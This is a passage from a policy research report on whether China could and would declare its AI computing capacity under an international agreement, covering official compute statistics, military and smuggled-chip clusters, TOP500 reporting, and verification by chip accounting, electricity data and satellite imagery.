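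The schedulable figure is much lower. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarises the data administration's annual report for 2025, which says the platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule 110,000 PFLOPS, about 7% of the national total at the end of 2025. Both figures can be correct, because a centre can report its load without letting anyone else assign it work.

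Scheduling requires the owner's consent, spare machines and software that runs on them. Programs written for Nvidia chips don't run on Huawei's without changes, and many centres in western China respond too slowly for some uses. Chongqing's plans suggest that the schedulable figure could rise quickly. The city's draft plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, defined scheduled capacity as the total that its hub schedules centrally, and set a target of 30,000 PFLOPS for 2025. The final version, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), sets a target of 100,000 by 2027, almost as much as the whole country had at the end of 2025.

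Chongqing also plans to use computing centres in Xinjiang, more than 2,000 kilometres away. If Chongqing and Xinjiang both reported those centres, China would count them twice. A declaration that listed each facility by address would avoid this, but one that added up provincial totals might not.

An agreement that asked China to declare the capacity "in" its national network would need to specify which of the three figures it meant. For mid-2026, China could truthfully have reported about 2.2 million PFLOPS, 1.45 million PFLOPS, or a far lower figure for the capacity it could schedule.

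### What the H100 conversion assumes

The table converts PFLOPS to H100-equivalents by dividing by 0.99, the H100's ordinary 16-bit rating. Nvidia also advertises a rating twice as high for calculations that can skip certain zeros. If Chinese operators used that kind of rating for their own chips, the true number of H100-equivalents would be lower than the table shows.

The official statistics have probably changed numerical precision before. The MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a target of 300 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025, of which 35%, or 105 EFLOPS, would be for AI. The AI figure reported for the end of 2025 was 15 times as high. China built very quickly, but the plan probably counted in 32-bit arithmetic, in which AI chips are several times slower than at lower precision.

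The conversion also treats all chips as interchangeable. Official statistics count "intelligent computing power", which typically includes chips for running AI models as well as training them, according to a translator's note to MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025). Ten small cards built for running models may have the combined rated speed of one H100, but they lack its memory and its fast links to other chips. So 2.6 million H100-equivalents doesn't mean China could train models as if it had 2.6 million H100s.

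The totals also don't show how the capacity is distributed. If the 1.37 million PFLOPS monitored in spring 2026 were divided equally among the 1,129 facilities monitored in 2025, each would average about 1,200 H100-equivalents, but the real distribution is much more uneven. China had built 42 large AI computing clusters by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 a machine called Sugon 8000 was running in Zhengzhou with 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards.

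An executive at Sugon, which built the Sugon 8000, told People's Daily that the machine had joined the national network's scheduling system. If China agreed to list the centres connected to the network but left out the Sugon 8000, the prediction that it would fully declare the network's capacity would be wrong.

### Company, military and classified centres

Company-owned centres are part of the monitored network. More than 200 providers offer computing through the industry ministry's platform, and the procedure for joining a regional node covers cloud companies, telecoms operators and data-centre firms. The monitoring may not include clusters that a company keeps for its own research, because the interconnection plan asks leading companies to connect only their public capacity. The national total could still include these private clusters if the ministry collects figures from their owners,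 but the published totals don't break capacity down by owner.

The announcements don't mention military or classified centres either. Chinese law gives some reason to think that the monitoring platforms exclude them. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the Data Security Law of 2021 does the same for military data. Systems that handle state secrets must also follow the secrecy laws. These rules would be hard to reconcile with a military computing centre sending hourly data on its users to a city government.

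But these laws are about security and don't settle what belongs in a national statistic. Officials could add a rough military figure to the total without connecting any military machine to the platform. More likely, they leave military capacity out, since the ministry presents the total as a measure of support for the AI industry.

If a defence institute rents time from a commercial centre, the totals would probably include the centre's machines, because they belong to a civilian company. If the centre followed rules like Xiamen's, its operator would also have to name the institute as a customer, unless secrecy rules exempted it.

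Separate military rules wouldn't prevent China from declaring a military cluster to other governments. For years it has declared two army chemical laboratories to the OPCW. But the civilian platforms probably couldn't supply data on a military cluster, so the armed forces would have to provide it.

### From domestic monitoring to a declaration

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees computing infrastructure and houses the office that prepares China's chemical declarations. It also supervises the defence-industry agency that must approve the safeguards listing of imported nuclear equipment. A declaration of computing centres could go through much the same channels as the chemical declarations.

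But different parts of the ministry do the two jobs. The official who announced the September total heads its information and communications bureau, which has no obvious role in chemical declarations. The data administration, a separate agency, runs the platform at Pengcheng Laboratory, so the ministry would need its cooperation to use those records.

If an agreement required China to list every civilian site above, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents, officials could start with the records of both platforms. They would have to remove duplicates, convert the speeds to one numerical precision, and ask the owners of unmonitored centres for the same data. This might take weeks for the monitored sites. The others would take longer, and China might need a new regulation to compel private companies to answer.

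The declaration would also go out of date quickly. At the growth rate reported in September 2026, a year-old figure would be only about 40% of current capacity. According to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), the ministry's 2030 target is 9,800 EFLOPS. That is almost four times the September level. Annual reporting suits chemical plants, but a computing agreement would probably need quarterly updates, which automated monitoring would make much easier.

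Monitoring would also make some omissions harder to excuse. Officials may not have known about the drug factory that was apparently missing from China's chemical declarations, but they could hardly claim ignorance of a computing centre that sent them data every day. Foreign governments could compare a Chinese list with the figures already published, and ask questions if it contained only 600 facilities or added up to much less than 1.45 million PFLOPS. But they couldn't identify the missing centres from these figures, because the totals don't include a list of sites.

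Better records would equally help a government that wanted to leave out some centres, because its officials would know exactly which ones to remove and how to adjust the totals.

This monitoring does not commit China to tell other governments anything. Beijing built the platforms to fill idle data centres and plan new ones, and it publishes the totals because they show rapid progress. It stopped reporting its civil plutonium even though it had promised to, and it could stop publishing these totals at any time without breaking a promise.

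## Computing capacity China has reason to withhold

The platforms that monitor China's civilian data centres probably don't cover the army's computers, and they may miss other important ones. Organisations in China have reason to withhold information about four kinds of capacity: military computers, the fastest state supercomputers, clusters that use foreign chips obtained despite US export controls, and the clusters on which leading companies train their models. Only the first is plainly military, so if China left all four out of a declaration, the civil–military distinction would explain only that omission.

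### What the Chinese army asks for in public

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many of its smaller purchases, and these notices are the best public evidence of the computing it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The notices include requests, some surprisingly detailed, for systems to track ships and submarines, support targeting and generate deepfakes. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes.

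In April 2026 two of the same researchers turned to hardware. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reported hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware since 2023. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In July 2024 another unit wanted to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia chips. (A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour.)

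WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, examined more than 3,800 tenders from 2019 to 2025 and found 540 requests by PLA units and academies for specific models of hardware. Nearly half were for the A100 and A800, two Nvidia chips now under export controls, according to The Wire China. Tom's Hardware, citing a New York Times account of the study, reported that the buyers included units that work on simulated nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks.

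The known orders are small. Sixteen H100s could run a good language model, but a developer training a leading one would want tens of thousands. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Nvidia has an interest in playing down military demand. The 540 requests probably add up to more than a few dozen chips, though the tenders don't show how many arrived.

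The notices can't show the size of the army's largest cluster either. The CSET researchers saw no classified documents, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. If the army wanted 20,000 chips for a secret project, it would be very unlikely to advertise for them on a public website. The notices are good evidence that the PLA uses AI chips, but very weak evidence about whether it has a large training cluster. An agreement that covered only sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents would exempt every purchase described here.

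The army has reasons not to declare a large cluster. Its address would help an enemy target it, and its size might hint at how important the work is. Naming the hardware could also hurt suppliers. In 2022 a Tianjin company called Sitonholy won a contract to supply accelerators to a cyber unit in Guangdong. The records don't show whether it delivered, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned it for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation.

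Yet the PLA published thousands of notices about sensitive projects. According to CSET, it wanted bids from commercial companies that had never worked for it, so the requests had to be where those companies could read them. The notices that Probasco and colleagues used are no longer online. The PLA may have taken them down because foreigners were reading them, or they may have expired. The PLA disclosed these projects to get bids, and a declaration to a foreign government would offer no such benefit.

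### The supercomputers that left the ranking

China has already taken part in one system for disclosing computing capacity, the TOP500 project, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. To enter, owners run a standard test called Linpack, in which the machine solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and submit the result. Each entry gives the machine's name, site, manufacturer, processors and measured speed, and often its power use. A declaration of AI clusters might ask for much the same information, but the TOP500 is voluntary and involves no inspections.

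China first took the top place in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking in 2010, and by late 2019 it had more than 220 of the 500 systems. China then stopped entering its leading machines. Tom's Hardware dates the change to about 2021, while The Express Tribune (2026) puts it in 2023. The earlier date fits the fastest machines better, because in November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a simulation on a new Sunway machine that its owners had not entered in the ranking. The later date may reflect when China stopped submitting smaller systems as well.

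Both outlets connect the halt with American sanctions. The US Commerce Department blacklisted the supercomputer maker Sugon in 2019 and several national supercomputing centres, including those at Wuxi, Jinan and Shenzhen, in April 2021. A TOP500 entry names a machine's builder and processors, which helps officials decide whose supplies to cut off. The evidence that the halt was meant to avoid further sanctions is mostly its timing, but the motive is plausible and would apply whether or not the machines were military.

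In June 2026 a Chinese machine led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers for the first time since 2017. The machine, LineShine, is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen and had never been listed before. It reached 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 quintillion operations a second, which was more than 20% faster than the American machine El Capitan (TOP500, 2026).

Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, told The Express Tribune that he was surprised by the decision to submit LineShine, though not by its speed. Experts thought China wanted recognition for its chip design. LineShine uses a Chinese processor, the LX2, and a Chinese network to connect the processors. The TOP500 description names both but omits the factory that made the chips, which is probably the detail American export-control officials would most like to know. The Shenzhen centre also had less to lose from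 publicity because it was already on the blacklist.

LineShine's entry did not mean that China had resumed regular reporting. China had 30 systems on the June list and the United States had 162, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). LineShine kept first place in November, and TOP500 noted that nobody had reported another large Chinese system.

LineShine also reveals little about China's capacity to train AI. It uses only general-purpose processors, with no separate AI chips. It came fourth, with 7.92 exaflops, on a test that allows lower-precision arithmetic. That is about the combined 16-bit rating of 8,000 H100s, although H100s wouldn't reach their full rating on the same test. China therefore gained prestige from the entry while disclosing little about the computing that would matter to an AI negotiator.

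Most big commercial AI clusters, in China and elsewhere, are missing from the ranking, although Microsoft has a machine in seventh place. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, said LineShine would not make the top five if the largest cloud companies submitted their systems. China compares less well on government machines. The United States lists El Capitan, including its location and power consumption, even though it belongs to the agency that maintains America's nuclear warheads.

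The withdrawal resembles the end of China's civil plutonium reports. In both cases, China stopped volunteering information after the drawbacks of disclosure grew. The supercomputer case also shows that China can resume reporting when it has something to gain. But the ranking is a contest, so a country can drop out without giving other governments much reason to complain, whereas leaving an arms control agreement would be more awkward.

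### Chips that export controls should have stopped

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refuses to grant one. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had still brought in chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity.

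Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had alleged were diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, with a central guess that outsiders detect about a quarter of smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell, and got 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely on press reports and a few cases appear in both.

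Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of them to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the rest went to China. In a third, much smaller case, which rests on a plea deal, a company called Hao Global sent 1,776 chips that investigators believe reached China.

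Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is large. China's customs service published the larger figure, so an ordinary civilian statistic revealed something that Chinese buyers had reason to hide, probably because the officials who compiled it had no reason to think about export controls.

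Outsiders can't tell whether the official national total includes the smuggled chips. If 660,000 H100-equivalents is a third of China's capacity, the whole is about 2 million, compared with an official figure of about 1.6 million for the end of 2025. The estimate is far too uncertain for that difference to show whether the official total leaves out the smuggled chips.

Some buyers publish their purchases of restricted chips. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 such chips in contracts that universities and research institutes published between July 2025 and mid-January 2026 (*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, 2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which bought four A100s, belongs to the industry ministry, which publishes the national totals.

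In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two Nvidia H200 chips for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) and posted the record on its website. It was one of 26 procurement and corporate records that Reuters reviewed for *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). The state supercomputing centre in Jinan also still gets Nvidia products despite US sanctions, according to *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (Radio Free Asia, 2026).

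Public institutions in China generally have to announce their purchases, so these records fit the obligation explanation rather well. The universities complied with this domestic rule even though disclosure could embarrass them abroad. Private companies, which probably have most of the smuggled chips, face no such rule. Some military sellers also take more care to conceal the chips. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) reports that procurement records often disguised American chips by describing the servers that contained them as domestic.

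A foreign link makes China less likely to declare clusters that use smuggled chips, whereas in several of the weapons cases it made declaration more likely. Canada had supplied the Qinshan reactors and Japan had left the chemical weapons in China, so both already knew something about what China was declaring. With smuggled chips, the foreign government tried to prevent the sale and may not know where the chips are.

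Suppose a Hangzhou company runs a shopping assistant on 5,000 smuggled B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. The work is entirely commercial, but declaring the site's address and chip type would reveal to Washington that its export controls had failed, and might lead investigators to the dealer. Washington could blacklist the company and cut it off from its other American suppliers. Beijing would also have a reason to leave the site out, because exposing the supply route could close it to other Chinese buyers.

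The company might want to hide the chips from Beijing too. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them, as Epoch AI notes, but the government wants companies to buy Chinese hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, but US rules require H200s ordered by Chinese customers to stay in China. A company that installs a legally imported H200 in Shanghai therefore follows the US rules but goes against Beijing's instructions. Scheduling platforms like Xiamen's collect the brand and model of every AI card, which gives such a company a reason to stay off them or to misreport. China could then unknowingly submit an incomplete declaration.

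American policy affects how strong this motive is. In January 2026 the Trump administration began allowing some H200 exports case by case, so an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer proof of smuggling. If Washington allowed more sales, or promised not to use declarations to enforce export controls, companies would have less to fear from being listed. China could also declare a site's total capacity without naming the chips, but inspectors who entered the building would see them.

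### What the leading companies disclose

Chinese AI companies tend to publicise their computing when the chips are Chinese. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, an announcement that supports the government's campaign for domestic chips. Outsiders learned about DeepSeek's computing partly through a leaked transcript of remarks by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible and draws partly on the transcript to consider what DeepSeek could do with its reported hardware.

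Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a site whose owner isn't trying to hide it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it held 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026, up from 19,000 fourteen months earlier. The estimate uses satellite images, company disclosures and the likely supply of chips. A local government even announced that another building had passed a completion check. (Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speeds, not the 16-bit speeds in China's statistics. The two methods agree for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits.)

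Huawei benefits from showing that it can run a large site on its own chips, and it has already been under US sanctions for years. A company running a similar site on smuggled Nvidia chips would have more reason to hide it.

Epoch AI treats other Chinese sites more cautiously. Its older dataset of GPU clusters omits the names and source links of clusters in mainland China and Hong Kong and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. A cluster of 15,000 chips and one of 24,000 would both appear as 20,000. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) says this protects public sources and makes owners less likely to remove information. It cites reports that China became less open after American think tanks drew attention to Chinese data.

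*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also withholds the method Epoch AI's researchers used to find Chinese clusters, explaining that Chinese websites cited in public reports had lost the relevant text or begun to serve malware. The precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking individual Chinese entries. The changes to the websites also suggest that some of today's openness depends on foreigners not making too much use of the information, and a treaty declaration would draw their attention to it.

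The dataset misses most GPU clusters. In early 2025 it covered an estimated 10–20% of GPU cluster computing power, both worldwide and in China, but only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Epoch AI calls the dataset's coverage of Chinese companies "particularly poor", and government and university clusters may make up much of what it found in China. Outsiders may therefore know least about the Chinese companies that matter most to an AI agreement.

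Some of these companies' computing is outside China. ByteDance and Alibaba train language models on advanced American chips in third countries, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. US rules generally allow this, subject to checks on who the customer is. A Chinese declaration limited to Chinese territory could truthfully omit the cluster where a Chinese company trained its best model. The country hosting the data centre would have to declare it, and might not know what the customer was using it for.

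Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Competitors can use the size of a cluster to guess how large a company's next model will be and when it might appear. American companies have the same worry, and they also keep many of their computing arrangements secret. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much of it they use.

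### Why the civil–military line is harder to draw for computing

Reactors and chemical plants can also serve both civilian and military purposes, but switching leaves traces. Diverting plutonium from a civilian programme leaves a shortfall that inspectors can measure. A pesticide factory that starts making nerve agent needs different ingredients and much more protective safety equipment, and it may leave residues that inspectors can sample. A computing centre, however, can run a bank's chatbot and model a missile on the same chips on the same day, without changes to the equipment. The only evidence may be the operator's logs and any records the customers keep.

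Institutions close to the military already rent commercial capacity. Besides buying chips, Northwestern Polytechnical signed five contracts in 2026 for computing from Chinese companies. Its cybersecurity school rented two servers with eight H200s each for seven months to adjust and train AI models, at about 441,000 yuan per server. In April another of its institutes bought computing services that required at least 24 A100s, to simulate structures and fluid flow. Baptista found little in the records about where the rented servers were.

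Nothing technical would stop the PLA from renting on a much larger scale. A supplier to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences offered H800s, which are about as fast as H100s but have slower links between chips, at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that price, 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost 216 million yuan, or about $30 million, and the PLA could use them for a large training run without owning a cluster that it would have to declare. However, the price comes from a much smaller order, and no public evidence shows that the PLA has rented on this scale.

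State supercomputers could take on military work even more easily. In 2024, a PLA unit wanted 10 million core-hours of computing. LineShine, with 13.8 million cores, could provide that in less than 45 minutes, although cores vary in speed.

The PLA can also benefit from a cluster it doesn't use, by running models trained there. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents and analyse flight paths, and another request was for one to help command groups of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the PLA could use one without DeepSeek's knowledge. As far as the two researchers know, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's most capable models. The clusters that matter most to the PLA may therefore be owned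 and used by civilians for civilian purposes.

Under a strategy called military–civil fusion, Beijing urges the army and state defence companies to work more with civilian firms, partly because the defence companies have struggled with AI. The industry ministry, which helps to count the country's civilian computing, also supervises Northwestern Polytechnical and six other universities known for defence research. The United States also shares computing between military and civilian users. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so American negotiators would have trouble with a rule that treated any data centre with a military customer as a military site.

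But the policy's existence doesn't show how far the integration has gone. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. However, state companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA held 11 of the top 15 places. Many private firms have sold something to the PLA without becoming part of its regular industrial base, and a firm that sells it translation software has not necessarily given the PLA access to its data centre.

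The evidence on computing supports the same conclusion. Most of the PLA requests for American chips that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for hardware on the army's own premises, while several sought cloud services. An army that worries about spies has good reason to keep secret data off servers it doesn't control. But Costello finds that military buyers increasingly rented computing from companies, so the balance may be changing. Many notices required Chinese technology, which makes clusters of smuggled Nvidia chips less useful to those buyers.

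Some links to the military are also weaker than they sound. Northwestern Polytechnical designs missiles, but it bought its two H200s for its management school, and its contracts don't show that the PLA used the chips. Most large commercial clusters in China probably do little or no military work. But Beijing could cite even one small defence contract as a reason to call a cluster sensitive in a declaration, and outsiders would rarely know how many of the cluster's chips the contract used.

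## Whether missing clusters could be detected

China declared its former chemical weapons plants and a working army laboratory under a binding treaty with inspections. If it did so because the treaty required it, similar rules might lead it to declare military computing clusters too. But inspectors would need a way to detect undeclared clusters. Otherwise, an AI agreement would work more like the biological weapons forms, where an omission carries little risk.

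Inspections could deter omissions without being certain to catch every one. China declared the army's 10-kilogram laboratory even though the OPCW would probably never have found it otherwise. But China had little to gain from hiding that laboratory. A hidden training cluster could give it an advantage over a rival, so the risk of discovery would have to be higher to deter China from leaving one out.

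### Declared and undeclared clusters

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing is used as stated, and that nobody is making large undeclared use of AI chips. The second task includes accounting for all the work done at known data centres and ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. "Large" means thousands of chips for several months, so the paper's methods aren't meant to detect an army laboratory with sixteen H100s.

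For declared clusters, the paper proposes security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. If a company reported that half its cluster had been idle all month, but the meter showed the cluster running near full load, inspectors could ask what the supposedly idle half had been used for. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around most of these methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

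Meters in declared data centres can't detect undeclared ones. To find those, governments would have to combine records of chip production and trade with electricity data, satellite images, intelligence and reports from staff. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and other open sources as supplements that are less robust than their main methods.

### How a chip balance works

Inspectors could keep accounts for AI chips much as the IAEA does for uranium. If the accounts and the declaration are both right, then

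declared stock = chips made + chips imported − chips retired − chips exported.

Suppose a country declares a stock of 900,000 H100-equivalents, while outsiders estimate it at 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of 100,000. If the outsiders' errors follow a bell curve, the true figure is within 100,000 of their estimate about two-thirds of the time.

The missing 100,000 H100-equivalents could be a hidden cluster. But even if the declaration were complete, the outsiders' estimate would be too high by at least that much about one time in six, and few governments would accuse another of cheating on that evidence. Yet a cluster of that size, running for 90 days at 40% of its rated speed, could perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough for a major training run.

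Governments could agree to act only on a gap of at least 200,000 chips, which would appear about 2% of the time even if the declaration were complete. But a country that had hidden 100,000 chips would then go undetected about five times in six. Repeating the calculation every year wouldn't help much, because old errors carry over into later years. If analysts missed 80,000 chips that smugglers brought in during 2024, those chips would be missing from every later balance until they wore out.

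The accounts would improve if inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory or crossed the border. If China's stock of chips kept growing at its recent rate, chips acquired before an agreement took effect would make up only about 17% of the stock two years later, so uncertainty about them would matter less. Counting new chips would depend on China letting inspectors into its chip factories, which may be as sensitive as the clusters.

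### The balance for China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese buyers had acquired by about the beginning of 2026.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total in China | 1,816,000 | about 1.2–2.5 million |

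The total and its range are calculated from the other rows, assuming that the three errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped. This gives a standard deviation of about 390,000, nearly four times that in the example. It is only an approximation because the error in the smuggling estimate is lopsided.

A missing cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of the estimate's standard deviation. China's declaration could fall about 640,000 H100-equivalents short of the estimate before error became an unlikely explanation. That shortfall is nearly eight times the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. The official total for the end of 2025, about 1.6 million, is well within the estimate's range of error.

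Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents instead would raise the total to about 2 million and the standard deviation to about 430,000. A single court case can also change these figures. ChinaTalk's model raised its figure for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors charged the Supermicro employees.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) argue in *No Red Flags* that smuggling is larger still, and that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1.3 kilowatts, so that much power could run more than a million H100s. The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, and part of their evidence is private.

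The public evidence is trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Nanos and colleagues explain that much of this gap comes from a difference in recording rules, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. A server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China therefore appears only in China's figures for trade with Taiwan. The category also includes ordinary servers, but machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. The data are good evidence of a large trade in AI servers, though they don't show where in China the servers went.

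### Errors in production, location and retirement

Counting the output of Chinese factories would have missed many of Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. By March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one, so those chips contained about 2.4 million dies. TSMC could in principle have supplied all of them, although Chinese factories also made some.

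Inspectors could also estimate how many AI chips were made from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. AI chips need this memory, and Epoch AI finds that shortages of it have been limiting Huawei's output. If records showed enough memory for 500,000 chips and Huawei reported making 300,000, inspectors could ask about the difference.

A balance also needs a rule about location. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were held in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile equals about a third of ChinaTalk's total. Whether China could truthfully leave it out would depend on whether the agreement covered Hong Kong and uninstalled chips.

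ChinaTalk separately estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100-equivalents in other countries, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is more than they get from any single source in China. A balance covering only Chinese territory would exclude this overseas capacity.

Nobody has good figures for retired chips, and ChinaTalk doesn't subtract any. If 5% of the chips in the table had failed, the true stock would be about 91,000 H100-equivalents lower, which is more than the capacity at Horinger. A government could also explain a gap in its accounts by claiming that the missing chips had failed. Inspectors could guard against this by requiring owners to keep failed chips, with their serial numbers, until someone had checked them.

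A companion ChinaTalk article works from demand instead, estimating that China's chatbots, recommendation systems, video generators and other AI services require about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Because chips sit idle part of the time, the article assumes 55% use, which raises the requirement to at least 431,000. At 30% use, it would be 790,000. With training and computing abroad included, the two articles reached nearly the same total of 2.8 million. This agreement makes the total more credible but doesn't help find a secret cluster, because an estimate based on known services leaves out any model that outsiders haven't seen.

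### Electricity and staff

Comparing servers' electricity needs with local capacity can show that a claim about where they went is implausible. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received the servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. The servers had probably gone somewhere else.

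The same check is much weaker in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, map more than 1,000 data centres with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 megawatts if it used the same Huawei chips as Horinger, or about 70 megawatts with Nvidia's B200s. Either is less than 1% of the national total, and other published estimates of that total differ by a factor of 15. Records for individual sites would be far more useful, but Chinese grid companies hold them, and the state owns the largest of these companies.

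Building data centres takes many people. According to a local report, nearly 30,000 construction workers were working on 22 data-centre projects in the zone around an AI campus at Ulanqab when Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues toured the campus for *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Most builders wouldn't know which chips a building would hold or who would use them. The smaller number of engineers who run a cluster would know more.

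Suppose 1,000 people know about a hidden cluster, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a foreign inspector in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. If only 100 know, it falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and people's decisions to talk wouldn't really be independent, since a government can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once. Baker and colleagues favour whistleblower programmes and interviews partly because they need no new technology, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved.

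Intelligence agencies could look for missing clusters by intercepting messages or recruiting insiders. They already do this without a treaty, but other governments find their evidence hard to check. The United States made an accusation about China's chemical weapons and later withdrew it, which is a reason to use intelligence mainly to decide where to look.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses another possibility, technology that lets regulators check where a chip is. The United States could require it on exported Nvidia chips, and if a chip sold to Malaysia turned up in Shenzhen, that would be strong evidence of smuggling. Huawei's chips would have it only if China agreed to install it.

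### What satellite images show at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips, which produce far more heat than ordinary servers. Epoch AI excluded that zone and studied four buildings in the other two.

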